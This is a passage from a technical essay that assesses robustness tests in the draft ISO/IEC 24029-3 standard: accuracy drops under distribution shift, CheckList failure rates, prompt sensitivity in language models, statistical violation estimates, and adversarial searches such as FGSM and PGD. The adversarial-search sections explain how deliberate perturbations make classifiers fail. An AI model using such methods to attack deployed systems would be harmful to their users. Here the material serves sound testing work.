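A network with an original accuracy of 85% therefore drops by about 14 points, and one with 95% by about 7. To stay below a threshold of 5 points, a network on this line needs an original accuracy of about 98%, so meeting the robustness threshold depends mostly on high original accuracy. Individual networks deviate a little from the line, and one with 97.1% dropped by only 4.1 points. On ImageNet-C, however, more accurate networks often did not have smaller drops, so testers can't apply the same correction for original accuracy everywhere.

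Recht and colleagues found the likeliest cause of the drops in how people had chosen the photographs. They had shown candidates to paid workers and recorded what share of the workers picked each one as an example of its class. For the original ImageNet test photographs, the average share was 71%. From the same pool of candidates, they then built three test sets of 10,000 photographs and checked the labels by hand:

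| Selection | Average share of workers | Average change in accuracy | Average network at a 5-point threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points | Fails |
| Every photograph at 70% or more | 85% | −3.2 points | Passes |
| The ten most often picked in each class | 93% | +2.1 points | Passes |

This is a problem for the draft's rule, which allows the two sets to come from different sources. Suppose a tester uses the original ImageNet photographs as the normal set and collects new ones at dusk. The new set could produce a drop of 11 points even if dusk made no difference. A careful tester would also collect new daylight photographs in the same way as those at dusk and compare the two new sets, but the draft does not require such a control.

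Testers have to choose which changes to include, because they can't test every possible one. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls robustness to every corruption an "ill-posed problem", because nobody has formally described what "every corruption" would include.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate robustness from accuracy. They first fit a curve $\beta$ to ordinary networks, which gives the accuracy one would expect on the altered data from a network with a given accuracy on the normal data. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is the amount by which it exceeds this expectation:

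$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy on normal data and $\text{acc}_2$ the accuracy on altered data.

With the CIFAR-10 line as $\beta$, network A performs about as expected: the line predicts 87.9% for a network with an original accuracy of 95%, and A has 88%. A network that falls from 90% to 83% fails the 5-point threshold but does 3.6 points better than expected, while one that falls from 98% to 93.5% passes but does only 0.6 points better. A researcher looking for a new training method would be more interested in the first of these two networks.

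A network can also have high effective robustness and still perform worse in practice. Taori and colleagues took short series of video frames that look alike to a person and scored each network on the worst frame in each series. On one such set, networks trained against adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But those built on ResNet-50 scored on average 8.5 points lower on these frames than ResNet-50 without that training. Their accuracy dropped less than expected because it started lower. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on altered data that a training method causes.

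Effective robustness has a practical drawback in a conformity test because the tester needs scores from many other networks on the same two datasets. Taori and colleagues could fit the curve to 78 ordinary ImageNet networks, but a firm that makes a turbine controller has no comparable set of networks.

They also tested 204 networks in 213 settings to see whether robustness to artificial corruption predicted robustness to the new ImageNet photographs. The correlation in effective robustness was only 0.24. Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions, but none predicted every natural change. A supplier who tests a network on photographs with computer-generated fog therefore has weak evidence of how it will perform with a new camera or in a new city. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but even the best network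 in the comparison lost 7.5 points on the new ImageNet photographs.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how often a model's accuracy on normal data predicts its accuracy on altered data. They trained more than 3,000 networks and other models and plotted the two accuracies against each other on a scale stretched towards 0% and 100%. For satellite images, with normal data from 2002 to 2013 and altered data from 2016 to 2018, the points lay almost exactly on a line ($R^2$ of 0.984, where 1 is a perfect fit). Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but hardly ever off it. If such a line has already been measured, a tester can predict a model's drop in accuracy fairly well without testing it on altered images.

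Miller and colleagues found a weaker linear relation for some artificial corruptions, such as random noise, for one way of dividing a collection of wildlife photographs into training and test data, and for tumour detection in tissue samples. In the tumour task, networks with 95% accuracy on samples from the hospitals in their training data scored between about 50% and 95% on samples from a new hospital, where 50% is no better than guessing. The hospitals stain and photograph their samples differently. A buyer would have had to test these networks on the new hospital's samples to find out which to avoid.

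These figures all come from networks from 2021 or earlier, and a classifier from 2026 will score differently. But the design of the test has not changed, and a new network's drop will still depend on its accuracy on unaltered data and on how the tester chose the altered data.

### A trial in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP, which tried out assessment methods on real applications. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis wrote the final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). According to Numalis' *MLEAP project*, the company's team was led by Arnault Ioualalen, who edited Parts 1 and 2 of the ISO/IEC series. The report expresses the contractors' opinion and does not bind EASA, but the agency expects the findings to support its rulemaking on AI.

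The project has three applications. One transcribes the spoken instructions of air traffic controllers, another finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and the third consists of networks that imitate the ACAS Xu collision avoidance table. One of the project's tasks was to find out how to verify that performance stays stable when the data is corrupted or naturally noisy.

The target for speech differs from the draft's rule because it limits the error rate in every condition, not the change between conditions. The recogniser should have a word error rate of no more than 10% regardless of noise, speed of speech and accent, including French and Chinese accents. Suppose recogniser C has an error rate of 4% for familiar accents and 9% for a strong French accent, while D has 12% and 13%. C would fail and D would pass if the tester allowed a rise of 3 points, but a ceiling of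 10% would reverse both results. The ceiling is the better criterion for a pilot who has to act on the transcript. A limit on the rise can still be useful as a warning, because a large rise may mean that a slightly stronger accent would push C over the ceiling.

The target for damage detection is 95% accuracy. If only 5% of the photographs show damage, a program that never reports damage would meet that target.

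The project also tested methods for judging whether a dataset is complete and representative, as the draft of Part 3 requires test sets to be. EASA lists more than fifteen factors that influence this judgement and reports that none of the tested methods could isolate even some of them. The results for tables and images were useful, but experts had to interpret them carefully. The results for speech were not helpful. A supplier complying with the draft can document why a dataset should be representative, but has no established tool to measure whether it is.

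### Cross-validation and bootstrap retraining

The draft of Part 3 also describes two methods that need no altered data. In cross-validation, the developer splits a dataset into equal parts called folds, trains a network on all but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. In the draft's version of the bootstrap, the developer draws new training sets at random from the original, with replacement, and trains a network on each. According to ISO/IEC, similar scores across folds suggest that "the model is robust", and the spread of the bootstrap scores gives insight into how robust it is to changes in the data distribution.

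Both methods test the training procedure. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer trains five networks, but the firm usually sells a sixth, trained on all the data. If the five scores are 92%, 93%, 93%, 94% and 93%, the procedure gives consistent results on data of this kind. The sixth network will probably score about 93% on more such data, but nobody has tested that network, in rain or in any other conditions.

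The folds also come from the same dataset, so they hardly differ from each other. If all the recordings come from Germany, no fold contains Austrian German. One variant in the draft, stratified cross-validation, makes the folds more alike by giving each the same proportion of classes as the whole dataset. With 95 cars and 5 airplanes in five folds, each fold has 19 cars and 1 airplane. This gives a fairer estimate of accuracy, but it removes differences in class proportions, which a robustness test might look for. The bootstrap has the same limitation because it only draws from existing recordings. A resample of 1,000 recordings contains about 632 different ones on average, and the rest are repeats.

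Another variant, in which each fold is a single item, has a further flaw as a measure of robustness. The draft treats wide fluctuation between items as a sign that the model is not robust. But a classifier scores either 0% or 100% on a single photograph, so the standard deviation of its scores depends only on its accuracy. At 90% accuracy, for example, it is always 30 points. The method also requires training the model 10,000 times for 10,000 photographs, which is infeasible for a large network.

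The draft describes cross-validation as giving "only a rough estimation" of how far performance can be maintained, and suggests using it to compare algorithms by their average performance. That use is sensible, and cross-validation also helps a buyer whose supplier retrains the network every month, because the buyer depends on the training procedure as much as on any one network. For networks that keep learning in operation, the draft separately requires tests on both the old and the new data distribution.

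Developers can adapt both methods to test robustness more directly. In cross-validation, they can make each fold a different hospital, region or type of microphone, so that every test involves a real change of conditions. This still tests the training procedure, but as the tissue samples show, it can reveal much that random folds would miss. The draft does not list this variant. With the bootstrap, the tester can resample the finished network's test results, without training anything. For networks A and B, the tester would draw 1,000 results from each set with replacement, recalculate the drop, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recalculated drops form an interval close to the one in the table above, which the tester can compare with the threshold.

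## Failure rate on altered text: from sentiment classifiers to language models

To measure a drop in accuracy, a tester needs the correct answer for every item. Suppose an airline wants to test a sentiment classifier, a network that labels customers' messages as positive, neutral or negative. To measure its accuracy on 10,000 messages, the airline would have to pay people to label them all. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC describes a cheaper test under the heading "Targeted assessment of the system's response to a perturbation". The tester writes a program that makes one specific change to a text, runs the network on both versions, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. The failure rate is the share of texts for which they aren't.

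The tester sets a threshold for this rate beforehand, and the system counts as robust to the change if its measured rate is lower. ISO/IEC intends the method for changes that people understand well enough to model explicitly, such as swapping two letters, rather than changes that nobody can model exactly, such as how people write when they are angry.

### Tests without labels

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, the method from which ISO/IEC takes three examples:

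- The program swaps a random letter with its neighbour, so that "thanks" becomes "thakns". The label should stay the same.
- It adds a random web address to the end of the message. Again the label should stay the same.
- It adds a positive phrase, such as "You are extraordinary." The network's confidence that the message is positive should rise, or at least not fall by more than a set amount.

The drafters list all three as examples of stability, although the third concerns sensitivity, because the output may change.

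None of these tests requires the correct label. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. A tester who does not know the sine of 1 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1 and for π − 1. Similarly, the airline can take 10,000 unlabelled messages, swap letters in each and count how often the model's label changes.

This saving makes the tests less reliable. A classifier that calls every message positive with the same confidence passes all three. The tests also require changes that keep the correct answer the same, which a program can't guarantee. For example, swapping two letters turns "sacred" into "scared", and a network that then changes its label may be right. If the threshold is 1%, a few such cases can decide whether the network passes.

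### What CheckList found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019. They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on film reviews. The test texts were unlabelled tweets to airlines.

| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
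| Random web address or user name added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Place name replaced | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Positive phrase added | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Negative phrase added | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

At a 5% threshold, Google's classifier fails all five tests and each of the others fails at least three. BERT and RoBERTa had scored 92.7% and 94.8% on ordinary film-review data, so their accuracy there was a poor guide to these failures. These products have since had years of updates, so the figures are out of date.

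The rates also depend on a tolerance. In the first three tests, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. They treated a BERT output as positive above a probability of 2/3 and as neutral just below it, so a typo that lowered the probability from 0.68 to 0.65 changed the label but did not count as a failure. ISO/IEC's version of the typo test has no such tolerance, so the same network could have a higher failure rate under the draft. Because the tolerance excludes some changed answers, the failure rate no longer limits how far accuracy can fall, as the share of all changed answers does.

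The commercial classifiers did worse on the CheckList tests that need labels. They were wrong at least 90% of the time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". A typo in such a sentence will often leave the classifier's wrong label unchanged, which the stability test counts as a success.

The failure rate also depends on who designs the test, because someone has to think of the changes worth testing. The team behind Microsoft's classifier had already tested it extensively, but in a five-hour session with CheckList they devised about 30 tests, implemented about 20 and found many previously unknown bugs. In another experiment, 18 people with some experience of language processing each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those working unaided found an average of 2.2 significant bugs, while those given CheckList's list of capabilities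 and sentence templates found 6.2. These averages are rough because each group had only six people.

### 299 tests without a failure

As with the performance drop, ISO/IEC sets no minimum number of tests and no confidence level, so a tester could pass the classifier after altering a single message and seeing no change.

If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs a number of tests for which a network with a rate of 1% would get through without a failure at most 5% of the time:

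$$0.99^{298} \approx 0.05004, \qquad 0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495.$$

So 299 tests must all succeed. For a claim of less than 0.1%, the number is 2,995. If the tester allows for some failures, the numbers go up:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | No failures | At most 1 | At most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 tests | 93 tests | 124 tests |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 tests | 473 tests | 628 tests |

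The tester has to choose a column before testing starts. Someone who runs 299 tests, sees a failure and extends the run to 473 gives the network two ways to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

A network that meets the limit can easily fail the shortest test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a failure. With 628 tests and up to two failures allowed, its chance of passing rises to 39%. A supplier who expects to be only slightly below the limit should therefore plan for thousands of tests, which is practical when a program makes the changes and no one has to label anything.

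The tests also have to be independent. Ten different typos in each of 30 messages make 300 tests, but if the network classifies one message with low confidence, it may fail on all ten versions. Templates cause the same problem, because a single template yields near copies such as "I didn't love the food" and "I didn't love the flight". In the CheckList experiment, the people who used templates produced about 198 cases per test, which may contain much less information than 198 independent cases. The safest design is to draw 299 messages at random from the domain and change each one once. Even then, the claim covers only the kind of typos the program makes, while people also leave out letters and type the wrong words.

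### When the output is free text

Suppose the airline replaces the classifier with a language model that answers customers' questions. A proof isn't feasible for a transformer of that size, so the airline has to rely on tests. A customer asks whether a ticket is refundable, and the model answers, "Yes, until 24 hours before departure." The tester rephrases the question and gets, "You can, provided you cancel at least a day ahead." The two answers have no words in common but give the customer the same information. If the tester counts every difference in wording as a failure, the failure rate will be close to 100% and useless to the airline.

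A third answer might be, "Yes, until 24 hours before departure, minus a fee of 50 euros." It doesn't contradict the first, but a customer would want to know about the fee. The airline could settle such cases in advance by listing the facts that matter: whether a refund is possible, the deadline and the fee. This gives "the same output" a definite meaning again: the answers agree on all three facts. Questions about luggage need a different list, and it is hard to write one for a request such as "help me word a complaint".

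Otherwise a person or a program has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The contents list of SC 42's draft standard for evaluating language systems, ISO/IEC 23282, includes human evaluation, learned metrics and metrics based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words (DIN, 2026). An embedding-based metric might rate "your ticket is refundable" and "your ticket is not refundable" as highly similar, because only one word differs. People would notice the difference, but testing without labels was meant to avoid the cost of paying them. A second language model is cheap to use, but it makes its own mistakes.

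Those mistakes go straight into the result. If $r$ is the true failure rate, $s$ the share of real changes that the judge notices and $f$ the share of unchanged answers that it wrongly reports as changed, the measured rate will be about

$$rs + (1-r)f.$$

If the judge's false alarm rate $f$ is 2%, even a perfectly stable model appears to fail 2% of the time and can't meet a threshold of 1%. If the judge raises no false alarms but misses 20% of real changes, a model with a true failure rate of 1.2% appears to fail 0.96% of the time and passes. The tester therefore has to measure the judge's errors on pairs that people have checked, so the method still needs labels, though far fewer.

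### Chance or instability

Most language models choose each word at random according to calculated probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. If the airline's model answers "refundable" 90% of the time and "not refundable" 10% of the time, two answers to the identical question conflict in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A tester who asks the original question once and a paraphrase once, then compares the answers, would report a failure rate of 18% even if the paraphrase had no effect. If the paraphrase lowers the share of "refundable" answers to 80%, the answers conflict in 26% of cases, still mostly by chance.

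To separate the two, the tester has to ask each version many times and compare the shares. For a single question, about 200 answers to each version would usually be enough to tell 90% from 80%. Four would be too few, because a model that answers "refundable" 90% of the time gives that answer four times in a row 66% of the time, and one at 80% does so 41% of the time. Asking hundreds of questions a few times each and averaging the results takes fewer queries than asking every question 200 times, but it no longer shows which questions are unstable.

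Developers can also simplify the comparison by switching off the random choice, so that the model always chooses the most likely word. But if customers get the random version, the tester has examined a different system. A drop in an answer's probability from 51% to 49% would also reverse the result, while a drop from 95% to 60% could go unnoticed. ISO/IEC's failure-rate rule assumes one output per input and gives no guidance on this.

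### The domain of a general assistant

For the sentiment classifier, the tester can describe the intended domain as "tweets in English to an airline". A general assistant accepts text on any subject, in many languages. A maximum prompt length bounds this domain in the sense of Part 2, but the tester still cannot draw a representative sample of 299 prompts, because nobody knows how often each kind of prompt occurs until people use the assistant.

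The airline can narrow the claim to refund questions asked in English by ticket holders, and draw its sample from last month's conversations. A firm that sells a general assistant could make a separate claim for each common use. Neither approach would support the broader statement that "the assistant is robust to rephrasing", which a buyer might prefer.

Paraphrases also make it harder to distinguish normal data from altered data. A message with a typo has a correct original, but "Can I get my money back?" and "Is my ticket refundable?" are both ordinary questions, so neither is a natural baseline. It makes more sense to test a set of equivalent questions and report the spread of results or the worst result.

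### Measured effects of wording and format

Studies of altered prompts, the texts that users give to a language model, have found anything from no reliable effect to a difference of 45 points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), one of the most recent, found no reliable effect. Its questions ask what to deal with first, such as an unframed watercolour or a healthy dog in its waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Two judges checked every paraphrase of these questions, and the researchers dropped any that either judge objected to. They then put each remaining paraphrase to four models, four times each, and compared the answers with those to the original questions. On 262 matched prompts, the share of answers that put the subject (here the dog) first did not shift reliably for any model.

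This design is careful, but it doesn't measure ISO/IEC's failure rate. If 20 prompts switched from the dog to the painting and another 20 switched the other way, the overall share would stay the same, even though the answer had changed on 15% of the prompts. The researchers limit their conclusion to the template rewrites they tested.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) has a larger collection, with 132,000 prompt variations. It reports that prompts with better average performance are also more stable under changes of style, and that stable prompts tend to contain technical terms and explicit instructions. Part of the link between performance and stability could be arithmetic, since a prompt that averages 98% has little room to vary. A firm can still use the finding when it writes the fixed instructions for its own assistant, but it can't control how customers write.

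Changing a prompt's layout can also change a model's accuracy. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) covers 140,000 answers from four models on seven tasks, with five kinds of wrapper, meaning the fixed text around a question. Its main measure is the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst wrapper. The researchers padded the prompts to the same number of characters to keep length from distorting the comparison. The gap differed sharply between models, and much of it depended on whether a program could read the answer. Suppose a model scores 80% with one wrapper, where the program can read 98% of its answers, and 62% with another, where it can read only 75%. Among the readable answers, the model gets about 82% right both times. The unreadable answers are real failures if software processes them, but a customer reading them on a screen might notice nothing wrong.

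Chance also accounts for some of the gap between the best and worst wrappers. The study has 1,000 answers on average for each combination of model, task and wrapper. If the true accuracy were 80% with all five wrappers and the answers were independent, the best and worst measured accuracies would still differ by about 3 points. A supplier who quotes such a gap should report an interval with it, as the researchers do for their measures.

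Some changes of format alter the task itself. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) compares multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in and open versions of the same question, and explores whether training on several formats makes models more consistent. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random would score 60% on open questions, 70% with four choices and 80% on true/false questions. The 20-point gap between open and true/false questions comes from guessing, so a tester has to subtract it before calling the model unstable.

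Prompts often include a few worked examples, and *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates them could shift accuracy by 30 points. Guessing does not explain this result. Since the correct answers stay the same, at least 30% of the model's answers must have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which is above any plausible threshold. But a customer who types a question never sees these separators, so the developer can choose one, keep it fixed and leave it out of the list of perturbations.

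Free-text tasks are closer to what customers do. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, that compares a model's performance on equivalent versions of each request. Even strong open models did much worse on the worst version, and which version that would be was often unpredictable. The same review cites a study of 11 classification tasks in which larger models were comparatively robust. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) quotes a 2024 result for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and 54.9% with its best. That model dates from 2023, and its successors may well do better. The same review also cites a more lasting finding from another 2024 study, that different paraphrases changed the ranking of the models. That study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and over 6.5 million instances. A buyer who compares two models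 with one prompt each may therefore pick the wrong one.

*POSIX* (2024) noted that standard benchmarks neglected prompt sensitivity and that the documents suppliers published with popular models often omitted it.

### SC 42's projects on language systems

SC 42 has not yet finished a standard for testing language models. There is no sign of a fourth part of ISO/IEC 24029 that would cover them, but five other projects are relevant:

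| Project | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Applying general software-testing standards to AI | Published in November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation of AI systems | Final text in February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming of AI systems | Registered in April 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Text-to-text systems that use generative AI | Registered, with a working group's draft |
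| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language-processing systems | Public enquiry until November 2026 |

Only Part 2 of the testing series has been published, according to the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) page *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025* (2025). Part 2 selects tests based on a system's risks, and its final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) includes special tests for data quality and for AI models. Part 3 covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026 (ISS, *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3.2*, 2026). Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It applies to all types of AI system (ISS, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, 2025), so it is not specific to language.

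The draft of Part 3 refers testers to ISO/IEC 23282 for language metrics. According to *ISO/IEC DIS 23282* (2026), a page from the Finnish standards body SFS, the standard specifies how to measure the quality of a system's results, including requirements for the metrics and test data. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Natural Language Processing* (2024) presents it as part of a family that starts with a technical report on language tasks. The contents list has entries for sentiment analysis, question answering and even paraphrase generation, but no heading on robustness. A tester would therefore take the metric from 23282 and the threshold rule from Part 3, but still have to decide how to handle random answers. In Germany, DIN (2026) is accepting comments until 4 November, so there is time to ask for guidance on this.

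Part 8 of the testing series is closest to the airline's problem. Singapore proposed it, and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind for generative AI, although ISO still lists it as an approved work item, an early stage. It covers red teaming and benchmarking (scoring a system against criteria fixed in advance). The proposal, in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, justifies a separate document on the grounds that the output of these systems is "less bounded and predictable" than that of other AI.

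The proposal aims for results that buyers can compare, but it rules out specific quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. Two suppliers could both follow the document, one testing 50 prompts and the other 5,000. If neither saw a failure and the prompts were independent, the first could claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5.8%, and the second that its is below 0.06%.

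## Failures near a given input: random sampling and adversarial search

A failure rate across thousands of messages shows how robust a network is to one kind of change. A tester can also examine changes to a single input, either by estimating how likely a random small change is to cause a failure or by searching for any change within the limit that causes one. A network that rarely fails under random changes can still fail under one found by searching.

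The two-input network returns class A for the input (1, 0.6), and the earlier proof guarantees this class as long as noise moves each reading by less than 0.6. For larger noise, up to 0.8, suppose that every point in the square of possible readings is equally likely. The share of points that return class B is then

$$\frac{e - 0.6}{2e}.$$

| $e$ | Share of random points that fail | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Does a failure exist? |
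|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0 | No number is enough | No |
| 0.6 | 0 | No number is enough | Yes |
| 0.601 | 0.08% | About 3,600 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 7.1% | 41 | Yes |

At 0.6, all the failures lie on the bottom edge of the square, where the second reading is exactly zero. An edge has no area, so a random sample has zero probability of landing on it.

An engineer worried about electrical noise wants to know how likely it is to cause a failure. If somebody might tamper with the sensors, a rare failure is as bad as a common one, because that person can search for it.

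### Estimating a violation probability

The draft of Part 3, under the heading "Assessment through statistical reliability engineering", requires the tester to set a critical probability before the assessment. The system counts as robust if its probability of violating the property is lower. The draft gives no figure for this limit, but the tester can work one out from how the system will be used. A car camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. If each picture had a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong label, the system would mislabel one about every nine hours.

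A manufacturer might therefore want a critical probability of $10^{-12}$. With plain random sampling, the tester would need about 3 trillion samples around a single photograph for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used a technique from the 1950s to get around this, called multilevel splitting. For the two-input network at $e = 0.601$, it would go as follows:

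1. Draw 10,000 points at random from the square and compute the margin for each.
2. Find the level that separates the lowest tenth of the margins from the rest. Here it is about 0.238.
3. Discard the other nine tenths and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 points again. Move each copy around at random, but reject any move that leaves the square or takes the margin back above the level.
4. Repeat the second and third steps. The next two levels are about 0.022 and 0.0004.
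5. Of the points that remain, about 83% now have a margin of zero or less. The estimate is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.83$, or 0.083%.

ISO/IEC describes this method as splitting the input space. It is easier to understand as splitting one tiny probability into a product of larger ones, each of which is easy to estimate. With 1,000 moves per copy, each repetition takes 10 million runs of the network, so plain sampling needs far fewer runs when failures are common, as at $e = 0.601$. For a probability of $10^{-12}$, splitting takes roughly 110 million runs, compared with 3 trillion for plain sampling.

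If no failure exists, the levels approach zero but never reach it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. A reported zero means the product was too small to matter, which doesn't rule out a counterexample.

One test of the method used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A solver had already proved or disproved each of 500 properties of this network, and 172 had counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample to each of the 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling took three minutes and 10 billion samples per property, but missed the eight properties whose counterexamples were rarest. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, each splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

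Another experiment by Webb and colleagues shows why reporting robustness for a single size of change can mislead. They tracked a classifier of handwritten digits while a training method made it more robust to changes of up to 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Its robustness to changes of up to 0.2 also improved, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to get worse again after about 20 rounds of training.

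*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) argues that a violation probability is more informative than a yes-or-no verification because it also shows how likely a failure is. This is true at $e = 0.7$, but at $e = 0.6$ a solver is more informative because it finds a failure that has probability zero under sampling.

### A test with two samples

The other method ISO/IEC cites here turns the estimate into a pass-or-fail test. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (2021), Tit, Furon and Rousset often use only two samples at a time. At each step they discard the sample that is further from failure and replace it with a copy of the other. They then move the copy at random, but never as far from failure as the discarded sample was. The network fails the test if any sample fails within a fixed number of steps, and passes otherwise.

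With $N$ samples and a violation probability $p$, the procedure takes about $N \ln(1/p)$ steps on average to reach a failure. For two samples and $p = 10^{-30}$, that is about 138 steps. Tit and colleagues allow 167 steps, so that a network with exactly this probability would pass by luck only 1% of the time. At 40 moves per step, the whole test needs about 6,700 runs of the network, while plain sampling would need more than $10^{30}$. The 1% is approximate because the calculation treats each moved copy as independent of the sample it came from, which is strictly true only after infinitely many moves.

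Tit and colleagues compared the test with a verifier on 225 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property. The test passed all 107 cases that the verifier had proved and decided six that the verifier had left open. But it also passed nine cases that the verifier had not certified, and did so in each of ten runs, even with a critical probability of $10^{-50}$. They count these as false positives and attribute them to a critical probability that was still too high. For that to be the cause, the regions of failure would have to be remarkably small. With five inputs, a region that spans one ten-billionth of each input's range already has a probability of $10^{-50}$. The two samples may also have got stuck in a part of the input space from which they could not reach the failures.

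For handwritten digits, the comparison was with a verifier that uses approximations and so leaves some images undecided:

| Largest change in brightness (scale 0 to 1) | Images proved stable | Images that passed the sampling test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

An image that failed the sampling test has a known counterexample, so the share of images with no counterexample lies between the two columns. The range is fairly narrow at 0.015, but at 0.1 it runs from 22% to 85%, which is too wide to help a buyer much.

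The sampling test also works for networks that are too large for most verifiers. For ResNet-50, it took about 34 seconds per photograph at a change of 0.02 (5 steps on the 255-step scale), and 81 of 100 photographs passed with a critical probability of $10^{-15}$. At 0.06, 59 passed. The draft's rule can't be used to decide whether such a network is robust, because it compares one probability with one limit and doesn't state how many photographs have to pass. It also sets no limit on the chance of passing by luck, which Tit and colleagues control explicitly.

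Both methods treat the network as a black box. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset later proposed an estimator that also uses the network's gradients, which anyone with the weights can easily compute.

### What the sampling distribution assumes

A violation probability depends on how the tester draws the changes. Both papers mostly use a uniform distribution, in which each input moves independently and every change up to the limit is equally likely. Real noise often follows a bell curve, with many small errors and a few large ones. If the noise on each reading of the two-input network has a standard deviation of 0.2, the bell curve gives a violation probability of about 0.13%. A uniform distribution with the same standard deviation never moves a reading by more than 0.35, so the probability is zero. Halving the bell curve's standard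 deviation to 0.1 lowers the probability to one in a billion, so an error in measuring the noise can make the estimate badly wrong.

Several inputs also tend to change together, as when fading light scales both readings equally, and independent noise doesn't represent such changes. ISO/IEC requires the tester to base the critical probability on several things, including the task and the use case, but the choice of distribution isn't among them. A critical probability of $10^{-15}$ means little unless the supplier also states and justifies the distribution it refers to.

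When a network has many inputs, a small deliberate change can cause a failure that random noise would almost never cause. Take a simple image classifier in which each of 3,072 brightness values has an equally small effect on the margin, with some raising it and others lowering it. Suppose that moving every value by $e/2$ in the worst direction brings the margin to zero. Random changes of up to $e$ mostly cancel each other out, and a standard inequality for sums of random numbers puts the probability of a failure below $10^{-166}$. This classifier would pass with any critical probability mentioned so far, even though an attacker needs only half the permitted change to make it fail. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsuitable where there is an effective adversary, since the distance to the nearest counterexample may then matter more than how common counterexamples are.

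### Searching for the worst change

The draft covers deliberate changes in a short passage headed "Measuring adversarial robustness". The tester sets a maximum perturbation, searches within that limit for changes that cause errors, and reports the share of inputs that the network then misclassifies.

ISO/IEC names two established methods, both of which use the gradient. For each pixel, the gradient shows whether making it brighter or darker increases the network's error. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that increases the error. According to the *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, this method treats the error as if it changed in a straight line near the input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each and pulls the result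 back whenever it exceeds the limit. It therefore works better on networks whose error follows a curve.

Near (1, 0.6), the margin of the two-input network depends only on the second reading, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the first unchanged and lowers the second by $e$. At $e = 0.601$, this single step reaches (1, −0.001), where the network returns B. Random sampling would need thousands of attempts to find such a failure.

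The draft also lists "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis". Mechanistic interpretability is research into what the internal parts of a network compute. The draft doesn't explain how to use it to produce a perturbation or give a reference, so the entry is of little use to a tester.

*Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry* reports values of the measure on CIFAR-10 images. One of the networks had adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly generates adversarial examples and trains the network to label them correctly.

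| Largest change per brightness value | Misclassified by the ordinary network | Misclassified after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 19.2% |
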